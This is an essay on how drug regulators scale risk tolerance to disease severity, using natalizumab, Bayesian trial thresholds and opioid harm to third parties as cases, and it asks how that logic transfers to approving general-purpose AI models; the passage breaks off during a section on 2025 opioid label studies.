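# Severity-scaled risk tolerance as a model for approving general-purpose AI

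## How the seriousness of a disease changes the risk regulators accept

Severity-scaled risk tolerance is the practice of accepting more risk, or more uncertainty, from a product when the need it meets is more serious and the alternatives are worse. The practice comes from drug regulation. A regulator may approve a cancer drug that damages the heart in some patients but refuse a hay fever tablet that does the same, because a person with cancer has far more to lose by going untreated.

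Governments and companies now face a similar decision about when an artificial intelligence (AI) model is safe enough to release. A model that helps a doctor recognise a rare disease seems to justify some risk. But the same model also does trivial tasks, such as writing birthday poems. Its benefits come in small amounts to a very large number of users, and its worst harms could fall on people who have never used it. Whether regulators should "accept more risk when the need is more serious" for such a product depends on why that rule works for drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, is a useful example because it has explained its reasoning in some detail.

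### What "safe" means for a drug

Under US law, a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA has found it safe and effective for the use on its label. This is an example of approval regulation, in which a regulator must judge the evidence before anyone can sell the product. The condition and group of patients named on the label are the drug's indication.

A drug is "effective" if there is substantial evidence that it does what its maker claims. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a nonbinding guidance document, treats a drug as "safe" if its benefits outweigh its risks. Every drug can hurt somebody, so none would qualify if "safe" meant harmless. Because safety depends on this comparison, the same drug can be safe for one patient or disease and unsafe for another.

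The FDA calls the comparison a benefit-risk assessment, and its reviewers record it in a short table with four rows. The rows cover the condition (what the disease does to people, and how badly), the current treatment options, the benefit of the new drug, and the drug's risks and how to manage them. For each row, reviewers write the evidence and its gaps in one column and their conclusions in another. They then give an overall judgment. *Applied behavioral and decision sciences in support of US FDA's drug regulatory mission* (Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff, 2026) traces the table to a 2007 recommendation from the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, that the agency weigh risks and benefits more systematically. It explains the two columns as a way to keep scientific facts apart from value judgments. Reviewers don't reach the overall judgment by adding up the rows. The FDA describes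 it as qualitative and subjective, although statisticians have shown how to calculate the bar from the burden of a disease.

Severity enters the assessment in the first two rows, before anyone has looked at the new drug. The FDA may accept greater risk where no therapy exists, or where the drug meets an unmet need by treating a serious condition that available treatments do not treat adequately. The agency gives the example of patients who have not responded to existing drugs. The FDA is likely to tolerate less risk where many safer options are available. It is also stricter with preventive medicines, since the people who take them may be healthy.

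A drug can do more good when the disease is serious, so its benefit can outweigh a larger risk. Suppose a drug kills 1 in every 1,000 patients who take it. If their disease would otherwise kill 100 of those 1,000, and the drug halves that number, it saves 50 lives and causes one death. Given to 1,000 people with runny noses, the same drug would still kill one person but save nobody.

Real cases are less clear-cut, particularly in prevention. In 2019 the FDA reviewed an application to market ticagrelor, a drug that stops blood from clotting, for preventing first heart attacks and strokes. As Eggers and colleagues recount, the trial data suggested that the drug caused more harmful events, such as major bleeds, than it prevented. The reviewers then weighted each kind of event by its clinical importance, re-examined the main uncertainties, and became more confident in approving the new use. So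 although regulators tolerate less risk in prevention, they may still support a drug that appeared to cause more harmful events than it prevented.

Accepting more uncertainty about a drug's risks is different from accepting a larger known risk. For a serious disease with unmet need, the FDA may accept more uncertainty, for instance by granting accelerated approval, a faster route to market, or by accepting smaller trials for rare diseases. The obvious argument for this is that patients deteriorate while a longer trial runs. A disease's severity can justify approving a drug whose risks are large or poorly understood, but the FDA still requires substantial evidence that the drug works.

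The FDA also judges a drug by its effect on the whole group of patients in the indication. It may refuse a drug that some of them would gladly take, if the drug would do more harm than good across the group and doctors cannot tell in advance who will benefit. If doctors can tell, the agency can narrow the indication to those patients. It can also require a boxed warning at the top of the label, require further studies, restrict the drug to users who meet stated conditions, often with monitoring, or, rarely, remove it from the market.

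### Natalizumab and a rare brain infection

The case of natalizumab, which Biogen sells as Tysabri, involved nearly all of this. Natalizumab is an antibody that keeps immune cells from passing from the blood into the brain. It treats multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease that inflames the brain and spinal cord and strips the insulation from nerve fibres. *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment* (Tur, Tintoré et al., 2013) ranks MS as the second most common cause of disability among young adults.

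Biogen applied for approval of natalizumab in May 2004, and the FDA granted accelerated approval on 23 November. BioWorld reported that, in one year of data, patients who took the drug alone had 66% fewer relapses. Long-term safety data were more limited than the size of the trials suggested. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a presentation by Jones and Katz from the FDA's neurology division, counts about 4,000 patients in the main trials, but only about 1,100 people with MS who had received the drug for a year or more.

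Within weeks of natalizumab's approval, Biogen reported two cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection caused by the JC virus. The virus is common but normally causes PML only in people with weak immune systems. Both patients had MS and had taken natalizumab with an older drug, interferon beta-1a, for more than two years in a trial. One died and the other was left severely disabled. A third case, also fatal, was later found in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel inflammation for which Biogen was testing natalizumab. Biogen suspended all use of the drug on 28 February 2005, according to NEJM Clinician, and the FDA halted the trials.

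The original trials probably could not have caught this lethal infection. On current US figures, the risk is about 1 in 1,000 or less during a patient's first two years on the drug. Among 1,100 people treated for a year or so, one would expect at most one case, and quite possibly none. The FDA had accepted uncertainty about the drug's risks along with its benefit.

Natalizumab still returned to the market. Doctors re-examined the former trial patients and found no further cases, and in March 2006 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether to allow the drug back. All 12 voted in favor, as Psychiatric Times' *FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Approval Tysabri* reported, but 5 advised against using it as a first treatment. FDA staff had written beforehand that it was "unclear for which patients the risk-benefit profile would be acceptable".

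On 5 June 2006, in *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, the FDA allowed the drug only for people with relapsing MS who had not responded adequately to other treatments or could not tolerate them. It acknowledged that nobody could predict who would get PML, or prevent or cure it. FDAnews (2006) reported that the agency called the decision "rare" and expected more deaths.

Sales resumed under a restricted programme called TOUCH, in which every prescriber, infusion centre and patient must enrol. Before each infusion, staff go through a checklist of symptoms with the patient, and any positive answer stops the infusion until the prescriber specifically permits it. If Biogen does not receive the checklist, it stops sending the drug for that patient, with some exceptions. Doctors examine patients three and six months after the first infusion and every six months after that.

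The risk then turned out to be higher than first thought. A later update to FDA's *Historical Information on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* (2006) records that two patients in Europe developed PML on natalizumab alone in August 2008. This undercut the hope that PML came from combining natalizumab with other immune drugs. *Risk Knowledge in Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis (RIKNO 1.0)* puts the estimated risk at 1 in 1,000 when the drug returned and at 3.96 in 1,000 by June 2015. A year later, the worldwide count was 664 cases among about 152,500 treated patients, according to Krämer, Tenberge and colleagues (2017), in *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason for natalizumab discontinuation*. The estimate had roughly quadrupled, probably because more people had by then been on the drug for a long time, but natalizumab stayed on the market.

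What had improved was the knowledge of who was in danger. Because TOUCH follows every US patient, the FDA could see that the risk rose with time on the drug and with earlier use of immunosuppressants. In January 2012 the FDA (2012) added a third factor, antibodies to the JC virus, which doctors can find with a blood test. In Biogen's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the US label as revised in March 2025, the company puts the risk for patients without these antibodies at 1 in 10,000. For patients who have them, the label carries these estimates, drawn from about 100,000 treated Americans:

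| Time on natalizumab | No earlier immunosuppressant | Earlier immunosuppressant |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 months | below 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 25–48 months | 2 in 1,000 | 6 in 1,000 |
| 49–72 months | 4 in 1,000 | 7 in 1,000 |
| 73–96 months | 2 in 1,000 | 6 in 1,000 |

*New Algorithms Improving PML Risk Stratification in MS Patients Treated With Natalizumab* (Toboso, Tejeda-Velarde and colleagues, 2020) gives a wider range, from below 1 in 3,300 to about 1 in 50. The researchers built a statistical model from 1,240 patients in European hospitals, 35 of whom had developed PML. The infection was nearly seven times as common in their sample as in general use, so they scaled the model's estimates down. The 1 in 50 figure depends on few cases and a large correction, and the label is the better guide to the risk in the United States.

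In the model, patients with few antibodies and frequent relapses before treatment had the lowest risk, and those with many antibodies and rare relapses had the highest. If this holds up, natalizumab is least dangerous for some of the people with the most active disease, who have the most to gain from it.

It is less clear whether the restrictions prevent infections. Jones and Katz ended their summary of TOUCH by asking "Does it really help?", and Krämer and colleagues noted years later that the rate of PML had not fallen. The programme's clearest achievement is the data in the table above.

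The label also shows that regulators can hold one drug to different standards for different diseases. For Crohn's disease, natalizumab is still reserved for patients with moderate to severe disease who have not been helped by, or could not tolerate, both the conventional drugs and a newer class, the TNF-α inhibitors. They must stop if they see no benefit within 12 weeks. The MS indication covers adults with relapsing disease in general and no longer mentions failed alternatives, though Biogen tells physicians to consider whether the expected benefit offsets the risk of PML.

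### What patients said they would accept

If the rule reflects what sick people want, their answers ought to show it. They do so only loosely.

Heesen, Kleiter and colleagues (2010), in *Risk perception in natalizumab-treated multiple sclerosis patients and their neurologists*, gave a leaflet about PML to 69 German patients who were taking or considering natalizumab, and to 66 neurologists. They then asked at what level of risk each person would stop treatment. Some 49% of the neurologists would stop at 2 in 10,000 or lower, compared with 17% of the patients, while 29% of the patients and 3% of the neurologists would accept more than 1 in 100. The answer options jumped from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The actual risk for people treated for two years or more was then about 1 in 1,000, so the survey did not measure how many would have stopped at that risk.

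Both groups also overestimated the benefit. They believed that natalizumab had prevented progression over two years in 50% of trial patients, when the real figure was 12%. Even 12% is a large benefit, however. PML kills about 20% of those who get it and seriously disables about 40% of the survivors, as Tur and colleagues note, so roughly half of cases end in death or serious disability. At 4 cases per 1,000 patients, about 2 patients would die or be seriously disabled, while the drug would prevent worsening in 120. The comparison is crude, since one step of worsening is a much smaller harm than death and the infections accumulate over a longer period than the trial covered. But it suggests why the advisers voted as they did.

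A much larger survey, by contrast, found little tolerance for risk. The neurologist Robert Fox and colleagues asked 3,171 people with MS about an imaginary drug that would halve their relapses and slow disability by 30%. Cleveland Clinic's *A Window into Patients' Perceptions of the Risks of Multiple Sclerosis Therapies* (2019) reports that their tolerance for PML was 1 in 1,000,000, a hundredth of the risk natalizumab poses to its lowest-risk patients. Depending on the side effect, between 17% and 39% of respondents would take no risk at all. Differences in who was surveyed explain part of the difference from the German study. Nearly all of Heesen's patients had already chosen natalizumab, while only about half of Fox's respondents were taking any drug that alters the course of MS.

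The evidence on severity itself is mixed. In Fox's survey, people with greater disability would accept more risk, which fits the rule. Tur and colleagues asked patients how ready they were to continue a drug with a 1 in 100 risk of a serious side effect. Patients on natalizumab were readier, with an average score of 4.3 out of 10, compared with 2.4 for patients on milder first-line drugs. But within the natalizumab group, patients' neuroticism scores predicted their answers, while their disability and number of past relapses did not.

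Patients' decisions don't follow the risk neatly either. When Krämer and colleagues followed 669 German patients for about nine months on average, 11.2% of those without JC virus antibodies stopped the drug. The share was almost the same, 11.3%, among those with antibodies and more than two years of treatment, whose risk was far higher. The highest share, 20.4%, was among patients with antibodies in their first two years of treatment, some of whom may have stopped to avoid the later rise in risk.

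Patients differ enormously in how much risk they will accept, so the FDA cannot simply adopt their tolerance as its own. It judges how serious the disease is, sets an outer limit on risk, and lets patients decide with their doctors within that limit. This arrangement is easy to defend for natalizumab, because a patient who chooses badly is the one who falls ill.

### Five conditions, and why general-purpose AI strains them

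Natalizumab is close to a best case for the rule. Five things had to be in place for the FDA to apply it:

1. A named use. The agency judged the drug for relapsing MS and separately for Crohn's disease, so it knew whose need it was weighing.
2. A measured benefit. Trials had counted the relapses.
3. A beneficiary who also bears the risk. The person hoping for fewer relapses is the person who may get PML, and can refuse. (For some drugs, opioids among them, the FDA also has to count harm to other people.)
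4. Known alternatives. Older MS drugs existed, and doctors could say which patients had failed on them.
5. The power to restrict or withdraw. Supply stopped in February 2005, and when it resumed, each dose depended on a checklist.

Because a drug's label names its approved uses, regulators can accept more risk when the drug treats a serious disease than when it treats a minor one. Montelukast, which many children take, treats both asthma and allergic rhinitis (hay fever). Asthma is more serious and has fewer treatments. Eggers and colleagues describe how the FDA responded to reports of psychiatric side effects in 2020 by adding a boxed warning to the label and narrowing the approved use for rhinitis.

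A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, and its developer releases it without a single intended use. Chatbots that answer questions, draft letters and write software are a familiar example. The uses of such a model differ in seriousness, as asthma and hay fever do, but there are thousands of them and no label separates them. Someone may ask it whether a chest pain warrants an ambulance and, a minute later, ask it to write a pub quiz. If the regulator sets its risk tolerance by the first request, it accepts the same risk for trivial uses as for emergencies. Setting the tolerance by the second may keep a useful tool from people who have nothing better.

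The benefit is hard to measure for much the same reason. A drug trial has a main outcome, such as relapses per year. The benefits of a general-purpose model range from saving one person ten minutes to perhaps saving another's life, and ability tests measure what the model can do, which is different from what its users gain. The alternatives to using the model vary just as much. The person with chest pain might otherwise have a doctor next door, a search engine, last year's model or nothing, and the developer usually does not know which. In medicine, "unmet need" is defined for a patient group, but here it would have to be defined for each user, and perhaps for each question.

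People worry most about whether those who benefit also bear the risk. A patient can avoid any risk of getting PML from natalizumab by declining the drug, but nobody can opt out of the risk that a stranger will use a model to run a fraud or attack a hospital's computers. The people exposed to such risks are third parties who neither use the product nor chose the exposure. It is not obvious why a user's need, however grave, should raise the risk that they have to bear.

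AI is in one respect easier to restrict or withdraw than a medicine. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record how people use it, limit who has access, and shut it off within the hour, none of which Biogen can do with a dose a patient has already received. That advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, because anyone can then have a copy and no regulator can recall every copy.

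## Calculating the approval bar from the burden of disease

The FDA relies on judgment to decide how much extra risk a serious disease justifies. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) tried to calculate this in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* by working out how strict a drug trial should be if the only aim is to minimize harm to patients. They found that the answer varies more than twentyfold between diseases.

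They use Bayesian decision analysis, which means listing the ways a decision could turn out, giving each a probability and an amount of damage to health, and choosing the option with the lowest expected damage.

### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work (a type I error) or reject one that does (a type II error). The first error exposes patients to side effects with no benefit, and the second denies them a treatment that would have helped.

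In any trial, a useless drug may look good by chance, or a useful one may look bad. So before a trial starts, its designers set a minimum score that the results must reach. A higher minimum blocks more useless drugs but also more useful ones. The only way to reduce both errors at once is to enrol more patients, which takes time.

Almost all conventional trials give a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing, according to FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Companies then enrol enough patients to give a useful drug an 80% or 90% chance of passing. Montazerhodjat and Lo object that these numbers came from manufacturing, where rejecting a good product by mistake matters much less than denying a dying patient a drug that works.

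### Finding the least harmful trial

In the model, a drug either improves patients' health by a small fixed amount or does nothing except cause side effects. Before the trial, each possibility has a 50% chance. Harm can then arise in four ways:

| | If the drug is useless | If the drug works |
|---|---|---|
| During the trial | Patients in the treatment group get side effects | Everyone with the disease waits for the drug |
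| After a wrong decision | Everyone with the disease gets side effects | Everyone with the disease goes without the drug |

To put numbers on these harms, Montazerhodjat and Lo used the US Burden of Disease Study 2010, which gives states of health weights from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Mild anemia has a weight of 0.005, and terminal cancer without medication has a weight of 0.519. They calculated the severity of each disease by adding its yearly deaths to its patients' weighted years of disability, then dividing the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, and prostate cancer has a severity of 0.05. The burden data reflect the treatments people already receive, so a disease with good treatments has a lower severity. Severity therefore reflects both parts of the drug rule, how serious the need is and how poor the alternatives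 are.

The same formula gives 0.07 for the adverse effects of medical treatment in general, and the model uses that figure for the side effects of every drug. The expected harm of a trial is then the average of two amounts:

- If the drug is useless: 0.07 × (n + α × N)
- If the drug works: S × N × (β + 0.00004 × n)

N is the number of people with the disease, n is the number of patients in each of the trial's two groups, and S is the severity. α is the chance of approving the drug if it is useless, and β is the chance of rejecting it if it works. The 0.00004 reflects an assumption that the delay from adding one patient to each group causes people with the disease 0.004% of the loss they would suffer if the regulator rejected a useful drug outright.

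Montazerhodjat and Lo find the pass mark that minimises expected harm for each trial size, then look for the trial size at which that minimum is lowest.

For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients per group. In that trial, a useless drug scores 0 on average and a useful one 2.83, and luck typically moves the score by about 1 in either direction. If going without a useful drug were only as harmful as taking a useless one, the best pass mark would be halfway between those averages, at 1.42. But it is about ten times as harmful (0.71 against 0.07), which lowers the best pass mark to 0.59, compared with the conventional 1.96. A useless drug would reach 0.59 by luck 27.9% of the time.

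### How much the bar moves

Montazerhodjat and Lo repeated the calculation for 25 of the leading causes of early death in the United States. These are some of the results:

| Disease | Severity | Best trial size, per group | Best limit on approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
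| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 2,447 | 1.1% |

By this method, the conventional 2.5% limit is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. A diabetes drug, for example, would face a stricter test in a larger trial than it does now. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges for the best limit instead of single figures, with 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

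Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from the conventional trial design to the disease severity that would justify it. A trial with a 2.5% limit on the chance of approving a useless drug and an 85% chance of passing a useful one is the best choice only if the disease has a severity of about 0.02. At that severity, approving a useless drug is roughly four times as harmful as rejecting a useful one.

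The 27.9% is the chance that a useless drug passes, not the share of approved drugs that are useless. If half of all candidates work, that share would be about 22% for pancreatic cancer, compared with just under 3% under the conventional limit. The statistician Frank Harrell, whose argument appears in Ji (2026), *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, thinks regulators should look at the probability that the drug works, given the results, rather than at long-run error rates. In those terms, the 2015 figures imply that a regulator minimizes expected harm by approving any pancreatic cancer drug that has more than about a 9% chance of working after the trial. For prostate cancer, the threshold is about 58%.

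This goes well beyond current practice, since it relaxes even the FDA's demand for substantial evidence that a drug works.

In 2017 the method's developers applied it to ten large cancer trials then under way. In seven of the ten, the best limit was far above 2.5%. The biggest gap was in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The actual trial had 400 patients and a 5% limit, whereas the calculated best design had 104 patients and a 47.5% limit, which would let a useless drug pass almost half the time. For a colon cancer trial the two designs were nearly the same, with limits of 2.5% and 2.3%.

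For men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to hormone treatment, the best limit was 20.4%. In two trials for early-stage disease, it was 1.8% and 0.9%. The single figure of 1.2% in the 2015 table averages over all these men and would be much too strict for those who are dying. Drug regulators can avoid this problem by approving a drug for a narrower indication. That option isn't available for general-purpose chatbots, which people use for both grave and trivial needs.

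### Objections to the calculation

The results depend heavily on the prior, which is the probability, before the trial, that the drug works. When Montazerhodjat and Lo raise it from 50% to 60% for pancreatic cancer, the best limit rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, since a more promising drug justifies both a lower pass mark and a shorter trial. The 2017 work was just as sensitive. Lowering its prior from 35% to 20% reduced the best limit for brain cancer from 48% to 19%.

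A company would prefer a prior that favours its product. To guard against this, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek suggest in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* that companies state the prior clearly and that reviewers be able to see how much it affects the result. Scott Evans and three other biostatisticians are warier of Bayesian trials in general. They worry about priors chosen by sponsors and about assumptions that nobody can verify. The reply in Gelman's blog post *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) is that a prior is based on evidence too. Ji points out that conventional trials also rely on guesses, because a company has to assume how large a drug's effect is before it can decide how many patients to enrol.

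These replies work well where past trials give a good idea of the prior. They are less reassuring when 50% and 60% are both reasonable priors and the choice between them nearly doubles the answer. Montazerhodjat and Lo propose that the FDA supply the prior, because it sees every company's applications and knows more than any one company about what tends to fail. Having the FDA do this would at least remove the conflict of interest.

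The figure of 0.07 for side effects is also crude because it is the same for a harsh chemotherapy and a mild tablet. Results from earlier trials could supply a better one. The choice matters because the calculation in the 2017 work would approve most drugs after minimal testing if the harm from a useless drug were set to zero.

Lenient limits could also change which drugs companies develop. If a useless drug for brain cancer has a 47.5% chance of approval, a company may find it profitable to test drugs it has little faith in. The 2017 proposal was a temporary approval that lapses unless later data confirm that the drug works. But the model also takes the supply of new drugs as given, when some drugs never reach a trial because large trials are too expensive. To that extent, the calculation understates the harm of strict rules.

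The FDA may also be less rigid than a flat 2.5% would imply. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the agency already tolerates a higher chance of failure, case by case, for patients with few options, but has trouble explaining why the rules differ. The glioblastoma trial's 5% limit is an example. But informal flexibility has its own problems. In a survey of 912 FDA applications cited by Gelman and colleagues, the agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning.

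Informal judgment may also lean towards caution. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA worries too much about harms it causes by acting and too little about harms it causes by not acting, partly because it wants to avoid blame. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary in support of the 2015 calculation, uses the term "invisible graveyard" for the people who die for lack of a rejected drug. They are invisible because hardly anyone can name a person whom a rejected drug would have saved, whereas newspapers can find the victims of a bad approval. The calculation counts both groups, which is probably its main strength.

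The FDA has begun to allow for such methods. Its 2026 draft says a trial's success criteria might account for how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist, and might be chosen to minimise the expected loss from wrong decisions. Więcek's *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) welcomes this but calls it highly generic, since the FDA gives the idea only a paragraph or so.

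### Adding harm to other people

All the harm in this calculation falls on people with the disease. The formula has no place for anyone else, so it cannot be used as it stands for a product that endangers third parties. A simpler inequality makes the gap easier to see. Release the product if

p × B > H + E

Here p is the chance that the product works, B is the benefit to its users if it does, H is the expected harm to users, and E is the expected harm to everyone else. All but p must be in the same unit. Suppose the unit is days of healthy life per user, and that a product costs its users 2 days on average through side effects. These numbers are invented:

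| Expected harm to others (E) | Grave need (B = 100) | Mild need (B = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p must exceed 0.02 | p must exceed 0.5 |
| 50 | p must exceed 0.52 | no p is high enough |

When a product harms no one but its user, the inequality reproduces the drug rule. A 3% chance of success is enough for the grave need, while the mild need requires better than even odds. If each user's access takes 50 days from other people, the product for the grave need must work more often than not, and the product for the mild need misses the approval bar even if it is certain to work.

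A more serious need raises B but leaves E unchanged, because the patient's illness does not make strangers safer. A large enough B can still outweigh E, but B would have to reach 2,600 days to bring the required p back down to 0.02.

Under the inequality, a day gained by a user also fully offsets a day lost by someone else. Anyone who rejects that trade would want a separate limit on E that applies however much users benefit.

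The number of users matters more here than it does for an ordinary drug. In the Bayesian analysis, the harm from either wrong decision grows in proportion to the number of patients, so for diseases with more than about 200,000 patients the best limit hardly depends on how common the disease is. Harm to outsiders may not grow that way. Suppose that releasing a product makes outsiders lose 5,000 days in expectation, however many people use it. With 100 users, that is 50 days per user. With 10,000 users, it is half a day per user, and the required p for the grave need drops to 0.025. But if each new user adds the same risk to outsiders, E stays at 50 regardless of the number of users.

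### Which inputs exist

For a drug, regulators can usually find a defensible number for each term. For a general-purpose AI model, they can find some of them for some uses:

| Input | Drug | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance that it works | Trials, and the success rate of similar drugs | Tests of particular abilities, with no single meaning of "works" |
| B, benefit if it works | Burden-of-disease data and trial results | Studies of single uses, with no total across all uses |
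| H, harm to users | Side effects in trials and after approval | Error rates on known tasks, with patchy data on real use |
| E, harm to others | Often close to zero | Some counts of common harms, and no track record for catastrophes |

More research could fill many of these gaps. Researchers could test a chatbot that advises patients in a trial like those for drugs, and measure p, B and H for that use. E is harder to measure because its largest part may come from events that have never happened.

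Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known or measurable, from ambiguity, where they aren't. The danger of PML from natalizumab was ambiguous in 2004, but doctors have since counted enough cases to estimate its probability. Viscusi and Zeckhauser stress that some uncertainty always remains after testing and that regulators often learn about a drug's dangers only after it is on sale. This ambiguity shrinks as patients take the drug and doctors report what happens. With an AI model that might help someone start an epidemic, regulators can't wait for cases to accumulate, and they may learn little about a stronger model from the safety record of a weaker one.

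In the invented example, an E of 50 days could stand for a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event in which other people lose 50,000 days per user. Suppose one expert thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000. E is then 0.5, and the regulator should approve a product for the grave need if it has more than a 2.5% chance of working. Another expert thinks the chance is 1 in 100, which makes E 500, and then the regulator should approve no product for that need. If no data favour either expert, the regulator can still use a best guess, and a Bayesian would say that refusing to guess doesn't avoid harm, since delay also harms people. But the decision then depends almost entirely on the guess about E, and even a perfect measurement of p would not settle it.

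## Opioid painkillers and harm to people other than the patient

Opioid painkillers do great harm to people other than the patient (the E in the inequality above), and regulators have decades of data on it. Doctors prescribe opioids for advanced cancer and after minor surgery, and patients take home tablets that can kill someone else. A child may swallow one and, unlike a natalizumab patient, has no chance to refuse the risk. A visitor may steal a few, or the patient may sell or give away what is left. In a safety notice, FDA (2025) wrote that thousands of children go to hospital each year after taking medicine not meant for them, and that thousands of people die from overdoses involving prescription opioids.

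### How the FDA came to count other people

The law did not clearly require the FDA to consider these harms. According to the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a US consumer group, the agency only has to decide whether a drug is safe and effective when people use it as the label suggests, which does not include crushing a tablet and injecting it.

In 2016 the FDA commissioned a study of its opioid regulation from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. Public Citizen's *Comments on the Food and Drug Administration’s June 2019 Draft Guidance* (2019) quotes the main recommendations of the resulting 2017 report. The Academies wanted the FDA to consider the whole public when it advised on trials, approved opioids and monitored them after approval. This included considering a drug's effects on legal and, where possible, illegal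 opioid markets, as well as diversion, in which prescription drugs pass from lawful sources to people without a prescription.

In June 2017 the FDA asked the maker of Opana ER, a long-acting opioid tablet, to take it off the market. People were injecting a reformulated version of the tablet, and the drug had been linked to an outbreak of HIV, which can spread from people who share needles to people who have never taken the drug. According to CSPI, this was the first time the FDA had cited the "public health consequences of abuse" of an opioid.

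Congress gave this approach modest support in the SUPPORT Act of October 2018, a law on the opioid crisis. According to FDA's *Standards for Future Opioid Analgesic Approvals and Incentives for New Therapeutics* (2019), a notice for a public hearing, the relevant section required at least one public meeting on the obstacles to developing non-addictive treatments for pain and addiction. The meeting could also cover how to include abuse and misuse in benefit-risk assessments. Congress did not specify in that section how much weight abuse and misuse should have.

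The FDA published its draft guidance in June 2019, building on the Academies' recommendations (PharmTech, *FDA Publishes Guidance on Opioid Analgesic Drugs*, 2019). FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019) keeps the four-row table the agency uses for other drugs, but expands the risk row to also cover misuse, abuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose among people who are not patients, including children, teenagers and visitors in the patient's home.

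Some of these risks depend on how a company makes and packages the drug. A tablet's colour or flavour may attract a child, and a used skin patch may still contain a dangerous amount of opioid. A formulation meant to stop people snorting a drug may lead them to inject it instead, which can spread HIV and hepatitis. The FDA therefore wants companies to report how people already abuse similar drugs, and suggests using surveys, emergency visits, calls to poison centres, police data and internet forums.

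FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* shows that the agency reissued the draft on 13 May 2026, together with four other drafts on pain and addiction, and still had not finalised it by late October. The change seems to be mainly administrative. On the page for FDA's *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2026), the label has changed from "Draft" to "Draft Level 2 Guidance", but the summary is word for word the same. The FDA uses Level 2 for existing practices and minor changes, and Level 1 for larger changes and highly controversial matters. The public can now comment at any time, whereas in 2019 the FDA asked for comments within 60 days.

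Another reissued draft, FDA's *Development of Non-Opioid Analgesics for Acute Pain* (2026), also suggests light editing, because in it the agency still promises a future guidance on chronic pain even though it reissued its chronic pain draft the same day. If the Level 2 label is accurate, the FDA now regards counting harm to people other than the patient as largely settled practice.

### Whether severe pain still justifies more risk

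The FDA says in the 2019 hearing notice that it aims to reduce the serious risks of opioids as far as possible while keeping them available to patients who need them. It has no formula for weighing a patient's relief against someone else's overdose. Its decision on a new opioid depends heavily on what it compares the drug with.

The FDA compares a new opioid's harm to the public with that of painkillers already on sale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other people lose 10 days of healthy life for every patient treated with an existing opioid, and 11 for every patient treated with a new one. If patients switch from the old drug to the new one, approval adds 1 day of harm per patient. Counting only the difference is sensible in this case because refusing the new drug would leave the old one on sale. But if the new drug leads doctors to treat people who would otherwise have taken no opioid,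 each of those patients adds the full 11 days. The FDA would catch this effect if it followed the Academies' advice to consider the whole opioid market, but could miss it by comparing one tablet with another.

A company can win approval for a new opioid by showing that it works better than a placebo, while the FDA compares the drug's harm to the public with that of other opioids. Both comparisons make approval easier. The FDA also considers how the drug compares with existing painkillers, but the law doesn't require it to be better. The Academies gave the example of a long-acting form of hydrocodone, which did slightly better than a placebo on a pain scale. They thought it unclear whether the difference mattered to patients.

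Opana ER left the market even though it was meant for severe and persistent pain, as other long-acting opioids are. Patients who lost it could take one of those instead. Withdrawing every opioid would be very different because, according to FDA's *Development of Non-Opioid Analgesics for Chronic Pain* (2026), non-opioid drugs do not adequately treat a substantial proportion of people with chronic pain, and some of them need opioids.

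This suggests that severe pain still justifies considerable harm to outsiders, but mainly for opioids as a class. The FDA keeps them on sale knowing they contribute to thousands of deaths a year. For a single product, the seriousness of the pain matters less if patients have a close substitute that does less harm to others.

The conditions on use are also looser than for natalizumab, even though opioids endanger more people. Under the opioid safety programme, manufacturers must fund training and make it available to health workers, which is far less than TOUCH requires. Opioids have far more users, and most take the drug at home, where no nurse can carry out checks before a dose.

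### The 2025 labels and the studies behind them

In July 2025 the FDA required new labels for all opioid painkillers. Manufacturers had to remove the phrase "extended treatment period" from the approved use, because readers could take it to mean that data supported indefinite treatment. The labels also had to stress that higher doses carry more risk and that the risk persists throughout treatment. Long-acting opioids remain available for severe and persistent pain, but only when alternatives, including short-acting opioids, are inadequate.

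The changes followed two observational studies that the FDA had ordered manufacturers to run after approval. In the first, researchers recruited patients from 2017 to 2021 as they began long-term opioid treatment, and followed them for a year. One group of 978 had started long-acting opioids, and another of 1,244 had received opioids from the most tightly controlled class of prescription drugs for at least 70 of the previous 90 days. The researchers asked about misuse (taking the drug for a medical purpose but not as directed) and abuse (taking it for a non-medical purpose, such as getting high). They assessed addiction through interviews.

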